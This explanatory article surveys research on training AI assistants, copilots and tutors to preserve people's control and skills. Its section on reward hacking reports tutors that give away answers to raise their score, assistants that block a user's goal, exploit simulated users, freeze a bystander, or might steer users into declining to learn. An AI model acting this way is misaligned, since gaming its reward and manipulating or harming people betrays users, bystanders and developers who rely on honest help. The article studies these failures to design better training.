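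In the video game, 20 people steered a spacecraft towards a landing site with help from a software copilot that couldn't see the site. Calculating empowerment was too slow for a live game, so Du and colleagues used a proxy. At each moment, the software simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the spacecraft's final positions varied. People landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot whose training reward included this proxy, compared with 17% when the reward left it out. The copilot trained with the proxy mostly slowed the spacecraft and kept it stable. The study did not test how well people flew alone afterwards, so any control they gained may have lasted only while they had the copilot.

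Random continuations work badly in more complicated settings. Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, found that with five or more blocks in the grid, this method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They instead trained an assistant using an estimate of effective empowerment as its reward, and tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated player trained by imitation. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a random one and 5 with one trained by the older method.

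In one game, the new assistant waited for the player to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. Filling the other pot might have produced a meal sooner, but following the player increased the effect of the player's action. No real people took part, so it is unclear whether a person would have liked this help.

### Empower: leaving the decisions to the person

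Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. Long suggestions can be a nuisance, because the programmer accepts a large block and then has to repair the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the obvious part and stop before the next real decision:

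1. Take a program from a collection and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable each of the following tokens (words or parts of words) was, given the text before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, and stop before the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch of text and no more.

As a formula, the assistant learns to write i* tokens, where

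i* = the largest i for which −log₂ π(next i tokens | text so far) < η

Here π is the language model's probability, and the threshold is 2^(−η). Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51. With η at 0.32, the threshold is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. When drafting a budget, an assistant trained this way might fill in the names of the months and stop at the assumption about energy prices.

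This is very cheap. It needs only existing text, and nobody has to rate anything or take a test. The connection with empowerment comes from an inequality:

I(next token; later text) = H(next token) − H(next token | later text) ≤ H(next token)

The left-hand side is the effective empowerment of the person's next token, and H(next token) is how unpredictable that token is. Ellis and colleagues estimate the unpredictability from the token's probability in the program. A person can't have much influence through predictable text, so they lose little if the assistant writes it.

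The inequality gives only an upper limit, so text can be unpredictable without mattering. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does. If the later text includes the token itself, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and the measure is only how hard it is to guess what someone will type. Text that a model can easily guess may still be hard for a beginner to write. The formula for a running total is predictable to a model that has seen thousands of spreadsheets, but a new charity manager may need to write it several times before she can repair one.

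Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with the model Gemma-3-27B simulating the programmer. Gemma accepted or rejected each suggestion, then added up to ten tokens of its own. With all three of the assistant models they trained, Empower led to more correct programs than any alternative they tried. With the smaller Llama model, its success rate was more than double that of the best alternative.

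However, Gemma had also written the training programs. The collection paired each of 4,138 programming contest questions with one attempt by Gemma, whether or not the attempt worked. The assistant had therefore learned to predict the same model it later helped. Empower also produced more correct programs when a different model played the programmer, so this can't be the whole explanation. But the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes the method as needing examples of human-written text, and the 2025 experiments used none for training.

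The study with people is better evidence. Eighteen participants each worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes without an assistant and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
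|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length, in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred Empower, a result that would happen by chance about 3% of the time in a two-sided test. People accepted a higher share of Empower's suggestions, but it made fewer of them, so they accepted roughly 17 from Empower and 21 from the untrained model. They seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted them less. The study can't show how much of this preference came from stopping at decisions and how much from shorter suggestions in general. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulations. Participants in a pilot preferred η = 4, which lets the assistant learn stretches of text with a probability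 as low as 6%.

Nobody measured what participants could do after the task. The unassisted period came before both assisted periods. A programmer might enjoy using Empower but be no better able to change the program the next day than someone who had used the other assistant. Having participants spend a final 15 minutes alone adding a new requirement to the program would have tested this with little extra effort.

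### Practising where help makes a difference

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, did test people alone afterwards. They studied shared control, in which a person and a computer steer a vehicle together. Their method estimates how much someone could learn from a situation, s:

learnability of s = expected reward from s with help − expected reward from s without help

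A small difference suggests that the person can already cope, or would fail even with help. The computer steers towards situations with a large difference and gives less help there. It chooses a path using a weighted sum of the average learnability along it and the ordinary reward for driving well.

In the charity table, the manager's chance of fixing an error is 0.9 with the assistant and 0.2 without it, a difference of 0.7. For changing an assumption, the difference is only 0.1. An assistant using this method would therefore give her some hints and have her try to fix the error herself.

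The same difference measures how much she depends on the assistant. An assistant rewarded for increasing it could do so by making her worse at working alone. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this by using the difference only to decide where people should practise. In their studies with people, they also calculated the difference beforehand from other novices' driving and kept it fixed.

Each of the two studies had 30 people drive in a simulator. Ten practised with the new method, ten with ordinary shared control and ten alone, and everyone drove without help before and after practising.

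In the racing study, lap times improved about five times as much after the new method as after ordinary shared control. People who had practised alone improved their lap times more still, but those who had used the new method drove more smoothly and more like an expert, and had fewer than half as many collisions during practice. In the parallel parking study, the new method produced the largest gains in unassisted parking, mainly when starting from an angle that nobody had practised. It led to fewer collisions during practice than working alone but more than ordinary shared control.

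These results are promising, but a study with ten people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. The sessions lasted an hour, so they don't show whether the skills persisted. The method also needs an expert policy, a program that can choose a good action in every situation. One exists for parking a car, but a budget can be good in many ways, depending on what the trustees want.

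### Rewarding a tutor for a student's later success

A more direct approach is to reward the assistant when a simulated user succeeds at something afterwards. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did this with a tutor and a simulated student, both fairly small language models. After each conversation, the student attempted the problem several times, and the tutor's reward was

reward = share of correct answers − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

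Language models judged whether the tutor had given the answer away and whether its guidance was helpful. The researchers varied λ, the size of the penalty.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
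| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

A tutor trained without a penalty told the student the answer in nine conversations out of ten. The student could still see the conversation during its final attempts, so telling was the easiest way to raise the reward. Some tutors trained with low penalties asked questions such as "2+3=?" that left only the last step to the student. The penalty largely fixed this, but the judges then determined what counted as teaching. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did not test real students, and they point out that measuring real learning requires a delayed test on new problems.

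The reward also applied to a whole conversation, so every tutor message got equal credit. If a tutor gave one excellent hint and five useless ones, training would reinforce all six. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes dividing credit among the turns of a long dialogue as a real problem for this kind of training.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the final test. Their simulated student attempts a new variant of the problem, and the software hides everything the tutor said but keeps what the student wrote. A tutor therefore gains nothing by simply stating the answer. They also replaced the adjustable penalty with a rule that a conversation earns the reward only if the tutor's statements are correct and the tutor does not hand over the solution.

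Removing these parts one at a time showed that the student's improvement alone did not distinguish teaching from giving the solution. The conditions made the tutor less likely to hand over solutions, and the new-variant test improved results on other kinds of problem. One possible loophole is that the student's own words stay visible, so a tutor could get the student to copy out the method.

Other researchers have tried to make the simulated student more realistic. *PEARL* (2026) lets researchers set how much a student knows, how the student tends to think and how quickly the student learns. *StudentSim* trained one chess tutor with a simulated student built from a model trained to imitate students, and another with GPT-5.4 as the student. In a study with people, the tutor trained with the imitation model was better. Both tutors were rewarded for the quality of the move the student chose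 after reading their advice, but the better tutor's reward also included two scores based on its explanations, so a more realistic student may not account for the whole improvement. Neither reward measured whether a student would play better the next day.

Two features of this training could also work for delegation. The first is that the conversation is hidden. A simulated manager could receive the finished spreadsheet and try to remove a grant without seeing anything the assistant had said. The second is that the training software compares the eight conversations about a problem with one another, so anything they share cancels out. If an assistant made eight versions of the same budget, what the manager would otherwise have done would be the same for all eight, so it would cancel out too.

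### How training can raise the score without helping

The tutor that gave away answers is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Rewards for keeping people's options open can fail in several ways.

An assistant can create useless options. Training it on empowerment would favour a board of meaningless switches over working doors. Using a list of goals makes this harder, but an assistant could still add four nearly identical export buttons if each one counted as a separate goal. Developers can group similar goals and check whether real users ever want the new options.

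An assistant trained this way can also withhold help. When Du and colleagues set c too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept the spacecraft stable but prevented it from landing. An assistant rewarded only for the options a manager has might similarly keep offering her choices and never finish the budget. Penalising an assistant for helping too much carries the same risk. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' test, two versions of LearnLM, a specialised tutoring model, gave away the answer in fewer than 3% of conversations, but they raised the student's success rate by only 1.5 and 4.3 percentage points.

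An assistant can influence which goals the measure counts. In Du and colleagues' gridworld, the guessing assistant sometimes put a block on top of the person's true goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant got no further evidence about the goal and never moved the block. A budget assistant could have a similar effect by telling every manager to leave the formulas alone. Managers would then ask for fewer changes, and a list of goals based on their requests would no longer include editing. Setting the list before anyone delegates prevents this, as long as the assistant can't alter it.

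Training with simulated users has another weakness, because it rewards whatever works on them, even if it wouldn't work on real people. A simulated manager can read a 40-page guide in seconds and remember all of it. An assistant trained on her success might attach such a guide to every budget, even if real managers never open it. It might also learn phrases that cause one particular model to report that it understands. It would help to use several different simulators, and to score the edits that simulated users complete while ignoring what they say about them.

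An assistant can help its user at other people's expense. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. They trained each assistant only to help the user, then checked whether the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Grids where the bystander lost influence: assistant trained on the user's empowerment | Grids where the bystander lost influence: assistant trained to infer the user's goal |
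|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues count any drop as a loss, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could cause a "loss" in about half of the grids. Most of these figures are not far from half, but the 96% is much harder to explain by chance. The assistant with that figure froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to infer. The empowerment assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

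An assistant can also harm a bystander through neglect. In one grid, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left the box in place because the user never needed to go to that corner.

Rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment increased the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 grids where the ordinary empowerment assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and someone has to decide how much each person counts. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) raises the same issue for care, where a device that assists one person may operate in a home with family members and caregivers. At the charity, the treasurer might be unable to use a spreadsheet tailored to the manager's habits, and a test of the manager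 alone would not detect this.

### When people only want the job done

An assistant trained on even a perfect measure of options could be irritating. The manager who hates spreadsheets wants a budget, and she could fairly complain if the assistant set her exercises. Myers and colleagues acknowledge a more serious version of the problem. A couple who have a child will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

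Some options depend on the product and others on the person's skill. An unlocked spreadsheet with clear labels, in a format that other programs can open, takes none of the manager's time, and she can ignore those features until she needs them. Learning to repair formulas would take her an evening, which she may reasonably prefer to spend with donors. A developer could therefore reward an assistant for supporting the first kind of option by default, and the second only when the user has asked to learn.

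Rewarding editable products may become more important as models improve. West, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, expect that weaker models and people will find it difficult or impossible to follow what stronger models do. One possible reward would be

reward = quality of the budget + w × share of later changes that a weaker model can make

where w is a weight small enough that the assistant never gains by delivering a worse budget. The weaker model would get only the finished file, and the developer would keep the list of changes hidden and replace it regularly. None of the studies above tried this with spreadsheets. It would still miss everything about the manager's own skill, but it would be quick and cheap, and the developer could trace a failure to a particular cell.

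If an assistant earns a higher reward when users say they don't care about learning, it may learn to get them to say so. The developer should therefore ask users what they want in wording that the assistant can't change, and use the answer only to decide which options count. The developer should also make the choice easy to find and reverse, because a manager who chose "just do it" in her first month might answer differently after a funder withdraws.

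There is a reasonable case for going further and encouraging people to keep skills they would later miss, because someone who delegates a little more each month may never clearly decide to give them up. But the evidence on long-term skill loss is still too thin to justify overriding a plain request. An assistant could instead occasionally tell users that they haven't edited a budget themselves for a year, offer a short practice task, and leave the decision to them.

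### Which estimates suit which uses

An estimate that is too weak to train on may still be useful for evaluation (finding out how one assistant affects people's options), monitoring (watching for changes among the users of a released assistant), or choosing between a few finished models. Choosing between models gives a flawed measure far fewer chances to mislead than training does, because a measure used as a direct reward has to withstand thousands of attempts to raise it. The ratings below are judgements, and most are based on the assumption that the developer has checked the estimates that take fewer resources against real tests.

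| Estimate | Evaluation | Monitoring | Choosing between models | Direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted tests | Good | Fair, with small random samples | Good | Poor: too slow and expensive |
| Users' own reports | Fair, alongside tests | Fair | Poor | Poor: favours pleasing people |
| Counts from transcripts | Poor | Fair, for groups | Poor | Poor: easy to imitate |
| Model judges of conversations | Fair | Good, for finding cases to check | Fair | Poor alone, useful as a condition |
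| Checks of the finished product | Good for the product, no use for skill | Good | Good for the product | Fair, if the checks stay hidden |
| Simulated users who attempt later tasks | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair, with hidden conversations and regular real tests |
| Effective empowerment from logs | Poor | Fair, for unusual changes | Poor | Poor: rewards trivial influence |
| Individual power from tested success rates | Good | Poor: needs too many tests | Good | Poor: too slow and expensive |
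| Individual power from a model of the person | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor until the model is reliable |
| Satisfaction floor, with the success rate | Fair | Good, if users state their goals | Fair | Poor: favours easy goals |
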